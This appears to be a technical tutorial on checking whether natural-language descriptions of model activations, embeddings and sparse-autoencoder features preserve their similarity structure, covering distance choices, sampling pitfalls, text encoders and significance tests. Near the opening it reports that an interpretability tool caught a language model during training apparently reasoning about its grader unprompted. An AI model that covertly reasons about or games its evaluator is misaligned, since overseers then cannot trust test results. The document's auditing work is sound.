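# Measuring how well natural-language descriptions preserve the similarity structure of a model's representations

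## What is compared and what the scores are meant to show

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, call each of these lists an activation. Other systems keep one list for each item they handle, such as a film or a customer, and this list is usually called an embedding. Activations and embeddings are both representations, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for an input, an entity or a feature that a model has learned.

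Several methods turn a representation into a few phrases of English, called a description. The model or procedure that writes the description is a describer. Measuring how well descriptions preserve similarity structure means checking whether vectors that lie close together get similar descriptions and vectors that lie far apart get different ones. This matters because people read the descriptions instead of the vectors and draw conclusions from how alike or different they are. For example, two similar descriptions suggest that the model was in much the same state twice. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that developers commonly use one kind of describer to audit models before release. Researchers used this kind during the training of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about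 a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

### Vectors and the distance between them

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, and the distance is one minus that:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

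The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. In an invented example with embeddings of two numbers each, one horror film is at (3, 4), a second horror film is at (4, 3) and a romance is at (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine for the two horror films is 24/25, or 0.96, and their distance is 0.04. The romance is at distance 1 from the first horror film and 1.28 from the second. These three distances are the similarity structure of the set, and a table of them is its distance matrix.

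Ignoring the length of activation vectors is a choice, though often a harmless one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) scaled every activation to length one before training a describer on it. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two measures put all pairs in the same order.

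The distances show that the two horror films are alike, but not that they are alike in being frightening. The individual entries of a real vector don't show this either, so a person or a system has to put the content into words. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarise the usual explanation for why the entries don't help, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a language model has to represent more features than its vectors have entries, so features share entries and any single entry mixes traces of many unrelated things.

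### Four kinds of describer

In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to describe films from their embeddings, using MovieLens, a collection of 25 million ratings. They added an adapter, a set of extra layers that converts a film's embedding into the space the language model uses for its own tokens, and put the converted vector in the prompt in place of the film's title. A second language model, given the real titles, wrote the plots, reviews and comparisons used as training texts. They trained the adapter alone first, then the adapter and language model together. Because the language model received only a vector for each film, it could also describe points in the embedding space where no film exists.

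A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to bring the rebuilt vector close to the original, so nobody has to supply a correct description. This objective doesn't itself require readable text. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first train both halves on summaries, written by another model, of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer near the style it learned from those summaries. In one audit with an NLA, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led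 the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer plain-English questions about activations, such as whether the sentiment is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and add the activation to the oracle's internal state at that position. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's standing instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the tokens just before or after an activation. In their worked example, a model playing a game must hint at the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle names the word from the activations.

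An oracle's text depends on the question as well as on the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' evaluation scores by as much as 10%. Anyone comparing oracle descriptions therefore has to hold the question fixed, as Denamganaï (2026) did in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* by using one generic request throughout. In newer designs, a description can also depend on several vectors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding in activations from several layers and positions at once, and the improved NLA of Bazzani and Mossing takes in 28 layers plus a summary of earlier positions but reconstructs the vector of a single layer. It is then not obvious which vectors should be used to compute the distances.

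Labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are produced differently. An SAE is a network that splits activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the activation space, so it is a vector. *SAGE* (2025), which gives the example of an SAE with 16,000 features, defines the explanation of a feature as a text that accurately describes the input patterns that activate it. Training an SAE does not produce these explanations, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods that do. Typically, a researcher collects the passages on which a feature is most active and has a language model state what they have in common, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The language model never receives the feature's vector. If neighbouring directions get similar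 labels, it is because they are active on similar passages. The procedure does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested.

### Plausible descriptions and faithful ones

All of these describers write fluent English, which is easy to believe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. An interpretation can have either without the other. They give the similar case of a text generator that learns from written explanations, which will be good at producing convincing explanations that may not be faithful. A description of a vector is faithful if it is true of what the vector encodes.

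Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a passage about Korean historical records. The description had the right theme but included a false detail, that the passage referred to a particular source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. The researchers found this pattern to be typical. A reader without the passage would have had no reason to doubt the description. Claims about the model's own processing are harder to check because they can't be looked up in a passage. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from task to task and model to model.

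Šekrst and Geld argue against NLAs in particular that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. The argument seems sound, and it also applies to similarity structure. The reconstructor needs two different texts to rebuild two distant activations, so training does favour descriptions that tell activations apart. But Denamganaï observes that the training score compares each rebuilt vector with a single target, and a description never has to rule out a rival account of the same activation. Descriptions could therefore differ wherever the vectors differ and still be wrong about what the difference is.

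### First-order and second-order comparison

A first-order comparison tests whether one description matches one representation. This is difficult because the description is text and the representation is a vector. A text encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors, can convert the description, but its vectors may have a different number of entries from those of the model under study, and corresponding entries need not mean the same thing. The comparison therefore needs some way to relate the two spaces. Tennenholtz and colleagues had one for films because their film embeddings came from a text-reading model. They fed each description back into that model and measured how far the result lay from the original vector. They could not do this for users, whose embeddings came from ratings alone, so they proposed testing whether a ranking program could predict a user's preferences from the generated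 profile. In an NLA, the reconstructor learns to map descriptions back to vectors, and reconstruction scores measure how much of the original vector it recovers.

A second-order comparison tests whether the relations among the texts match the relations among the vectors. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, cite Shepard and Chipman (1970) for the idea, under the name "second-order isomorphism". Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, explain it with two cities. Madison, Wisconsin, is so much smaller than São Paulo that their layouts seem impossible to compare directly. But one can measure the distances between the city hall, airport, university and art museum within each city, then check whether the two patterns agree.

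The same method works for the three films. Suppose a text encoder turns their descriptions into vectors of 768 numbers. These can't be subtracted from vectors of two numbers, but the three distances between the texts, perhaps 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, can be compared pair by pair with 0.04, 1 and 1.28. In general, n items give n(n − 1)/2 distances on each side, however long the vectors are, so 100 items give 4,950. The choice of axes doesn't affect the distances either, because rotating all the vectors in a set together leaves every length and dot product, and therefore every cosine distance, unchanged.

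Neuroscientists adopted the method for this reason. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes how hard it is to decide which unit of a computational model corresponds to which channel of recorded brain activity. Comparing distance matrices makes that decision unnecessary. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* later applied the method to 24 object conditions. It computed the dissimilarities among them separately in brain scans, in electrical recordings and in the layers of an artificial network, and then correlated the resulting matrices.

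A second-order comparison never compares an item with its own text, so false descriptions can score well. If a describer calls both horror films tender love stories and the romance a horror film, every description is false. But the two love stories still resemble each other and differ from the third text, so the distances between the texts may match those between the vectors about as well as they would with correct descriptions. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that similarity-based methods in general leave open how to tell whether two representations capture the same information about the world. First-order scores can have a similar weakness when the bridge is itself trained. Denamganaï proves that if one swaps the words of all NLA descriptions by a consistent code and lets the reconstructor undo the code, every reconstruction score stays the same, even though a person who takes the words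 at face value reads different claims.

### Four measures from separate lines of work

The following chapters use four scores, since no single number covers all of this. Structure correlation is the correlation between the pairwise distances of the representations and those of their descriptions. Consistency is how well a description agrees with the representation it describes. Differentiation is how well the descriptions distinguish different representations. Stability is how little the descriptions and the scores based on them change when someone repeats the procedure.

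Descriptions can be consistent and stable without distinguishing the items they describe. Suppose a clerk at a lost-property office tags each of forty umbrellas "umbrella, used". The tags are consistent because each one agrees with its umbrella, and they are stable because a second clerk would probably write the same thing. But they don't help an owner find a green umbrella with a broken rib.

Something similar can happen to a describer. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for verifiably false ones to NLA training. When they applied these throughout training, the descriptions became "vague and hedgy", so they confined them to a short phase at the end. They did not measure differentiation in that experiment, but vagueness is an easy way to avoid false statements, and vague texts tend to resemble one another.

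No standard battery appears to combine the four measures. Structure correlation comes from psychology and neuroscience, where it was mostly used to compare judgments and brain recordings. The re-embedding test of consistency comes from Tennenholtz and colleagues' work on recommender systems. For differentiation, *SAEExplainer* (2026) counts how often SAE features that lie far apart receive nearly the same explanation. Stability is mostly checked by repeating runs. Bazzani and Mossing trained each NLA recipe from three random seeds, and declined to compare recipes on one evaluation because its results varied too much between seeds. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf sort the existing tests of neuron and feature labels into five families, from predicting activations to human ratings, but do not combine these four measures into one procedure. The published scores concern different vectors, films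 in one case and SAE features in another, so a good consistency score from one work and a good differentiation score from another can't be combined into an overall judgment of a describer, which requires computing all four measures on the same set of items.

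## Choosing the items and the two distance measures

The researcher chooses the items first, because a structure correlation only measures how well a describer performs on the items used to compute it. An item may be a token, a whole input, an entity such as a film, or an SAE feature. The describer usually determines which type to use. For example, an NLA takes the activation at one token as input, while feature labels describe SAE features. If the items are whole inputs, the researcher also has to choose between using one token's vector and averaging the vectors of all the tokens.

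### Sampling the items

Drawing passages from only a few obvious topics makes the test too easy. Suppose a researcher draws 50 passages about cooking and 50 about tax law, and the describer names each topic correctly but gets every finer detail wrong. The average distance between two passages is 0.3 if they share a topic and 0.9 if they don't, whether measured between their vectors or between their descriptions. Both sets of distances vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the variation in one set is unrelated to that in the other. About half of the 4,950 pairs cross topics, so the variance due to topic is about 0.25 × 0.6², or 0.09. The random variation adds 0.01, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9, even though it is zero within either topic. If the researcher instead draws five passages on each of 20 topics, only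 200 pairs share a topic, and the correlation for the same describer falls to 0.58.

Real similarity structures can match for this reason too. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compared image models with human judgments of how alike objects are. It found moderate correlations and suggested that broad categories might be responsible. Clustering the models' embeddings supported this explanation, because self-supervised models, which learn without human labels, had formed coarse categories much like the human ones. A moderate correlation may therefore reflect little more than agreement about broad categories.

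A researcher can guard against this by including many pairs that differ only in detail, and by computing the correlation within topics as well as over the whole set. Readers usually want descriptions to capture fine distinctions, because someone auditing a model rarely needs help telling apart broad topics such as cooking and tax law.

Even a few near-duplicate pairs inflate the score. For example, a sample might contain 50 unrelated texts and a lightly reworded copy of each. Each text and its copy lie 0.02 apart by both measures, while all other pairs lie about 0.9 apart, with the same unrelated scatter as before. The copies account for only 50 of the 4,950 pairs, but they raise the correlation from zero to about 0.44. Rank correlation reduces this to about 0.03, though it still gives about 0.75 for the sample with two topics.

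Different tokens from the same passage can have nearly identical activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, centred the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and averaged the dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart. The average falls as the gap widens, but more slowly in deeper layers. They attribute this to content that persists along the text. In an artificial language built from nested pairs of symbols, each hidden variable governs a stretch of two, four or eight tokens and contributes to the correlation only within that stretch. In real text, removing persistent SAE features from the activations lowered the correlation.

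Two tokens five positions apart in a deep layer will therefore tend to have similar vectors. They will also tend to get similar descriptions, because they share nearly all their preceding text. Taking one token per document avoids this problem. If that wastes too much data, a researcher can check the spacing between tokens with a method from *Priors in Time* (2025), which takes evenly spaced tokens and measures the cosine between each one and the tokens 5 to 20 positions earlier. The researcher can then widen the spacing for each layer separately until the cosine is no higher than between tokens from different documents.

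### Distances between representations

Cosine distance is the usual default, but it behaves badly when all the vectors share a large common part. Write each vector as m + a, where m is the average over the whole collection and a is the item's own deviation from it. If two items' deviations have length d and are at right angles to each other and to m, the cosine between the full vectors is

|m|² / (|m|² + d²)

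whereas the cosine between the deviations alone is 0. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured these lengths for the average vectors of token types in the language models GPT-2 and Gemma-2. At GPT-2's last layer, the typical deviation was about 0.3 times as long as the mean. By the formula, two unrelated items there have a cosine of 0.92. In the early and middle layers the ratio was about 0.8, which gives 0.61.

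This tendency of vectors to crowd into a narrow cone is called anisotropy. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) follows earlier work in attributing most of it to a few "rogue dimensions", which have exceptionally large values, and finds such dimensions in the speech model wav2vec2.

High cosines are a problem because the distances shrink unevenly. A correlation would ignore a uniform shift or shrinkage. An item with a long deviation points further away from m than the others do, which tends to increase its cosine distance from every other item, whatever its content. If the items differ much more along one direction than along any other, the distances mostly reflect that direction.

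Subtracting the mean before taking cosines removes the component the vectors share. Whitening also multiplies each centred vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the entries vary together, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) sampled 2,000 vectors from each of seven text models. Two of the models had mean cosines of 0.386 and 0.475 between random vectors, and whitening brought the mean cosines of all seven to between 0.001 and 0.040.

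If a researcher whitens 100 activations of 4,096 entries using a covariance Σ estimated from only those 100, every pair ends up at the same distance and no structure remains to compare. The estimate of Σ has to come from a separate sample with many more vectors than each vector has entries. Whitening also gives faint, noisy directions the same weight as those the model uses heavily. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) warns against treating anisotropy purely as a defect, since concentration along a few directions may be a simplification that helps a model generalise.

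Straight-line (Euclidean) distance keeps the vector lengths that cosine discards, and it gives the most weight to whatever varies most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained many small networks to each output two features of unequal difficulty. Their internal vectors still represented some features much more strongly than others, which distorted a similarity analysis based on Euclidean distance.

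The model's behaviour doesn't determine which distance is right. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied a trained network's hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, which leaves every prediction unchanged. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors still changed by 0.13 on average. On average, one or two of a vector's ten nearest neighbours were also replaced (the number of neighbours on both the old and new lists, divided by the number on either list, was 0.72).

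*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) reports a similar result from a milder change. In its simplest example, four artificial neurons respond to angles around a circle. Shifting every neuron's preferred angle by the same amount loses no information, but the cosine between the responses to two angles a quarter-turn apart can take any value between 0 and 0.5.

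Cain recommends using either quantities unaffected by such changes or explicitly chosen coordinates, such as whitened ones. There is a good argument for testing a describer in the original coordinates, since those are the vectors it received. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reconstruction reward for an NLA as −2(1 − cos), which is minus twice the ordinary cosine distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Training therefore rewards a small plain cosine distance. It takes little extra work to also report centred cosine, which is a stricter test because an NLA gets no credit for reproducing the part that all activations share.

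### Three kinds of similarity between SAE features

With SAE features, the researcher also has to decide which aspect of a feature to compare. For an input x, an SAE computes a strength hⱼ(x), never negative, for each feature j. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

a(x) ≈ h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + b

The direction dⱼ is the feature's decoder vector. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three similarities between features j and k:

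- Decoder similarity is the cosine between dⱼ and dₖ.
- Activation similarity is E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]), where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the two strengths are always in proportion and 0 if the features are never active together.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when one removes each feature. It is the average dot product of the two changes, divided by their typical sizes.

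They prove with two examples that decoder and activation similarity can vary independently, even if the SAE rebuilds every activation exactly. In the first, every activation is zg, a fixed direction g multiplied by a varying strength z. Feature j has strength z when z is at most 2 and is otherwise inactive, while feature k has strength z only when z is above 2. Both have direction g, so their sum always equals the activation and their decoder similarity is 1. But they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

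For the opposite case, let every activation be z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ at right angles. Both features have strength z on every input, but one has direction g₁ and the other g₂. Their sum again reconstructs each activation exactly, the decoder similarity is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

Labels written from active passages could track activation perfectly and still match decoder distances poorly. Suppose that z measures how formal a passage is. In the first example, the labeller sees mildly formal passages for one feature and very formal ones for the other, so it may well label the features differently even though their directions are identical. In the second, it sees the same passages for both features, so it has no reason to label them differently even though their directions have nothing in common.

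Causal similarity can differ from both. If the output depends linearly on the activation, causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. That transformation can greatly change the cosine. For example, if u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of 0.98. But if the rest of the model maps u to zero, only the v components affect the output, and the two features change it in opposite directions.

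These constructions show only what is possible. In trained SAEs, features with similar decoder vectors tend to have similar labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) had a language model explain features from their most activating passages, encoded the explanations with the text encoder sentence-BERT, and compared the cosine similarities between explanations with those between decoder vectors. The rank correlation was positive in 130 of 136 SAEs, with a median of about 0.43.

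Decoder cosine is a weaker guide to causal links. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a feature already present and a feature added by the next layer jointly predict a third, the target. They removed the added feature and called the link strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of 38,125 strong links in the small language model Pythia-160M, neither source feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. Among the top-ranked candidates in Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6%. This evidence is indirect, because one feature can influence another without the two having similar effects.

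Activation similarity also depends on the texts used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different random seeds on a very small model, and the average mismatch in activation patterns was 2.6% larger on stories about family than on stories about animals. They did not find a consistent difference in larger models.

The model therefore has no single similarity structure for labels to preserve, so a researcher has to say which one the labels should match and why. Activation similarity seems the fairest target for labels written from passages where the feature is active, since those passages were the labeller's only evidence. Decoder similarity suits someone who plans to steer a model by adding feature directions to its activations. Causal similarity suits someone who wants to predict what removing a feature will do, though it takes the most compute to measure.

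### Distances between descriptions

A text encoder processes each description once, and calculating the distances then takes little compute, whereas a language-model judge has to compare the descriptions in pairs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a judge rate the resemblance between two feature explanations from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose with the similarity of the features' vectors. This works well for selected pairs, but 1,000 descriptions make 499,500 pairs, and a ten-point scale leaves many of them tied.

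Human ratings are even more expensive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used eight annotators to collect three ratings for each of 90 pairs of chatbot answers. At three ratings per pair, a full matrix for 100 descriptions would take 14,850 ratings. It is more practical to have people rate a sample of pairs and use their ratings to check a text encoder or a judge.

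If a describer comes with a reconstructor that maps descriptions back to the original space, as an NLA does, the researcher can re-encode each description as a vector and use the same distance measure for descriptions and representations. However, these distances reflect what the reconstructor can recover from the descriptions, which may differ from what a reader can recover, as Denamganaï's proof about swapped words implies.

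### How far to trust a text encoder

Distances from different text encoders may match one another better than they match people's judgments. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts and encoded the definitions with three encoders. For each concept, the pairwise distances from their main encoder correlated with those from the other two at between 0.74 and 0.84. They also used the main encoder to predict which of two examples a person would find more typical, such as a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant", by choosing the example closer to that person's definition. The predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When people were asked again, they gave the same answer as before 89.3% of the time.

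Qiu and colleagues tested an encoder against human ratings of how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, so they usually shared a topic. This makes the test hard but relevant, because descriptions of neighbouring vectors will often share a topic too. Cosine similarity from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large recent encoder, had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852 but a human rating of only 3 out of 5. Using the same encoder to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.606, while BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap, reached 0.538. The exact gaps are uncertain with 90 pairs, but sentence-level matching is worth trying on descriptions that make several separate claims.

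Quantities are a known weakness of text encoders. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) encoded phrases such as "5 meters" with 24 encoders and checked whether the similarities followed the physical differences. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. The encoders averaged 0.36, and the best reached 0.50. The average encoder ordered 68% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the two encoders they examined most closely, 2.5 metres was closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

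The likely cause is spelling, since similarity between random numbers followed their written form more closely than their value in 19 of the 24 encoders. Size didn't help, as the version of Qwen3-Embedding with 8 billion parameters scored slightly below the one with 0.6 billion. Opitz and Michail fitted a regression that could give more weight to the useful entries of the vectors, but this raised the average τ on held-out data only from 0.33 to 0.36. With such an encoder, a describer that gets dates or amounts slightly wrong may score no better than one that gets them badly wrong.

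Nastase and Merlo (2025) raise a more general doubt about cosine in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. They encoded sentences with four BERT-family models, either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and tested both methods on 216 language tasks. In Electra, the two vectors for a sentence were almost at right angles but performed about equally well. In RoBERTa, they were close together but performed very differently. Distance was therefore a poor guide to what two vectors had in common. This finding applies only partly to description distances, because it compares two ways of encoding one sentence, whereas a distance matrix compares different texts encoded in one way. The models also lacked the training on sentence pairs that dedicated text encoders receive. Still, the results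 show that the method of turning a text into one vector can change the distances drastically, so the same method should be used for all descriptions.

### Templates, headings and length

Descriptions often follow a pattern. If every one begins "This activation represents text in which", the shared words move all the encoded texts towards a common point, and cosine behaves as it does for activations with a large mean. Shared genre can have the same effect. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) encoded papers on transportation research and found a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of papers. Subtracting the mean, removing the most dominant direction and rescaling every entry to the same variance brought the median down to −0.010.

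A template shared by all the descriptions mostly compresses the distances between them. A template used for only some descriptions distorts the distances more, because it sorts the descriptions into groups. Suppose a describer uses a heading and bullet points for activations from computer code, and a plain paragraph for activations from prose. The distances between descriptions may then reproduce the division between code and prose even if every claim in the descriptions is false. This would raise the score, as it did in the example of cooking and tax law.

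Whether layout has this effect depends on the distance measure. In a larger set of 500 pairs, Qiu and colleagues found that encoder similarity had almost no correlation with whether two answers matched in length (0.075) or in their use of headings (−0.020), but correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with overlap in wording. People did respond to layout. Their ratings of similarity in form correlated at 0.590 with matching use of lists and at 0.412 with matching length, and form affected their overall ratings even after allowing for meaning. With an encoder like this one, repeated phrases are therefore a bigger worry than headings. Human raters should be asked about meaning alone, and it seems prudent to give a language-model judge the same instruction.

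The simplest check is to delete the recurring phrases, encode the descriptions again and measure how much the distances change. Durstewitz and Buehler had every definition complete a fixed opening such as "A plant is", removed that opening before encoding, and limited the answers to between 100 and 150 characters. The distance between descriptions of unrelated items is also a useful baseline. Qiu and colleagues measured it with 10,000 random pairs of answers, which had an average distance of 0.895, compared with 0.176 for different models answering the same question. If descriptions of unrelated items are nearly as close as descriptions of related ones, a template may be the reason.

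The researcher can also compute distances between the descriptions using only their length, their opening words and whether they have a heading or a list, then correlate these with the distances between the representations. If this correlation is close to the one for the full descriptions, these surface features could account for much of the score.

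## Correlating the two sets of distances

Once each pair of items has one distance between its vectors and another between its descriptions, the structure correlation takes four steps:

1. Write the distances between the vectors in a table with one row and one column per item. Do the same for the descriptions, with the items in the same order.
2. Keep only the entries above the diagonal of each table. The diagonal holds each item's distance from itself, which is always 0, and the entries below it repeat those above.
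3. Write the remaining n(n − 1)/2 entries of each table as a list, and replace each distance by its rank, from smallest to largest.
4. Correlate the two lists of ranks. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Leaving the zeros in would raise the score of any describer, good or bad, because they match automatically.

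Rank correlation suits this comparison because the two kinds of distance have different scales. A text encoder's distance may not double when the distance between two activations doubles, but a rank correlation only requires them to rise together. However, it counts every pair equally, and in most samples nearly all pairs are far apart. In the earlier sample with 20 topics, 4,750 of the 4,950 pairs contain passages on different topics, so the score depends mostly on how the descriptions rank pairs of unrelated passages.

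Neuroscientists call this procedure representational similarity analysis. An early application compared the responses of people and macaques to the same 92 pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2022) note that responses in both species differed more between animate and inanimate things than between human bodies and human faces.

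Research on emergent communication, where neural networks invent a language to solve a shared task, uses nearly the same score, called topographic similarity. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) cites Brighton and Kirby (2006) for it. The score is the Spearman correlation between the distances among objects and the distances among the messages about them. The messages are strings of invented symbols, so the distance between two messages is the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one into the other, and the researcher needs no text encoder.

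### An example with five items

Suppose five items, A to E, have these invented distances:

| Pair | Distance between vectors | Rank | Distance between descriptions | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| CD | 0.15 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| BE | 0.40 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| AE | 0.45 | 4 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| CE | 0.60 | 5 | 0.70 | 6 | 1 |
| DE | 0.65 | 6 | 0.55 | 5 | 1 |
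| AC | 0.80 | 7 | 0.75 | 7 | 0 |
| BC | 0.85 | 8 | 0.90 | 10 | 4 |
| AD | 0.90 | 9 | 0.80 | 8 | 1 |
| BD | 0.95 | 10 | 0.85 | 9 | 1 |

A and B form one tight cluster, C and D form another, and E lies between them. When no ranks are tied, Spearman's correlation for m pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/990, or 0.927.

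### Testing the score against chance

The ten distances are not independent, because each item takes part in four of them. If the describer writes an odd text for E, all four of E's distances change together. With 100 items, there are 4,950 distances, and each item affects 99 of them. The standard significance formula assumes the distances are independent, so under that formula a correlation of only 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level.

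The Mantel test avoids the problem by shuffling items instead of pairs. Nathan Mantel proposed it in 1967 to check whether disease cases that are close in space are also close in time. To apply it here, the researcher keeps the table of vector distances fixed and randomly reassigns the descriptions to the items. This moves whole rows and columns of the table of description distances, so distances that share an item stay together. The researcher then recomputes the correlation and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original, whose correlation is at least as high as the original's.

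Five items allow only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 assignments, so p cannot fall below 1/120, or 0.008, even if the two structures match perfectly. In the example, two of the 120 assignments reach a correlation of 0.927, the original and the one that swaps the descriptions of C and D. The p-value is therefore 2/120, or 0.017, whereas the formula for ten independent pairs gives about 0.00006. Seven items allow 5,040 assignments. For larger sets, a researcher draws a random sample of assignments. With 1,000 of them plus the original, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001.

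A small p-value means only that the descriptions fit their items better than randomly assigned ones would, and a describer can achieve that by naming broad topics. Shuffling only within topics is a harder test, because every shuffled assignment then keeps the topics right. In the five-item example, four assignments keep each description in its own cluster. The original scores 0.927, exchanging A and B gives 0.891, exchanging C and D gives 0.939, and doing both gives 0.903. The original ranks second of four, so p is 0.5. The example therefore gives no evidence that the descriptions capture anything finer than the clusters, though with four assignments p could not have been lower than 0.25.

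### Mistakes inside a cluster

In this example, some serious mistakes also have little effect on the overall score. If a describer swapped the descriptions of A and B, the correlation would fall only from 0.927 to 0.891, which most readers would still consider very good. Swapping the descriptions of C and D would raise the correlation.

Two items in a tight cluster lie at nearly the same distance from everything else, so exchanging them changes the table very little. If their distances to all other items were exactly equal, the exchange would change nothing, and no statistic computed from the two tables could detect it. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a method from 2002 that matches concepts across two systems by using the relations within each system. In the five-item example, a search for the best-scoring assignment would swap C and D.

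A global score can miss errors inside a cluster. Computing the correlation within each cluster can reveal them if the clusters are large enough. Reading the descriptions of the pairs whose ranks differ most between the two sets of distances also helps.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) show what such a local check can find in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They measured how similarly SAE features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 activated over 10 million tokens, and linked the most similar ones. Some features pass almost unchanged from layer to layer, so their labels should hardly change either. In one chain of features across six layers, successive features have correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, but their labels range from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis".

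Balcells and colleagues looked for neighbouring features with inconsistent labels and found some that GPT-3.5 had labelled incorrectly. A few wrong labels among thousands would barely change a global correlation. But comparing neighbours only works for features with a close counterpart, and they found that more than half of the features in a typical layer had no counterpart in the next layer with a correlation of at least 0.95.

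### Other ways to compare the two structures

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each item's closest neighbours and ignores distant pairs. For each item, the researcher lists the k items with the closest vectors and the k with the closest descriptions, then calculates the fraction of the k items that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all items. The measure suits someone who will use descriptions to search for similar vectors, since the search returns only the nearest ones.

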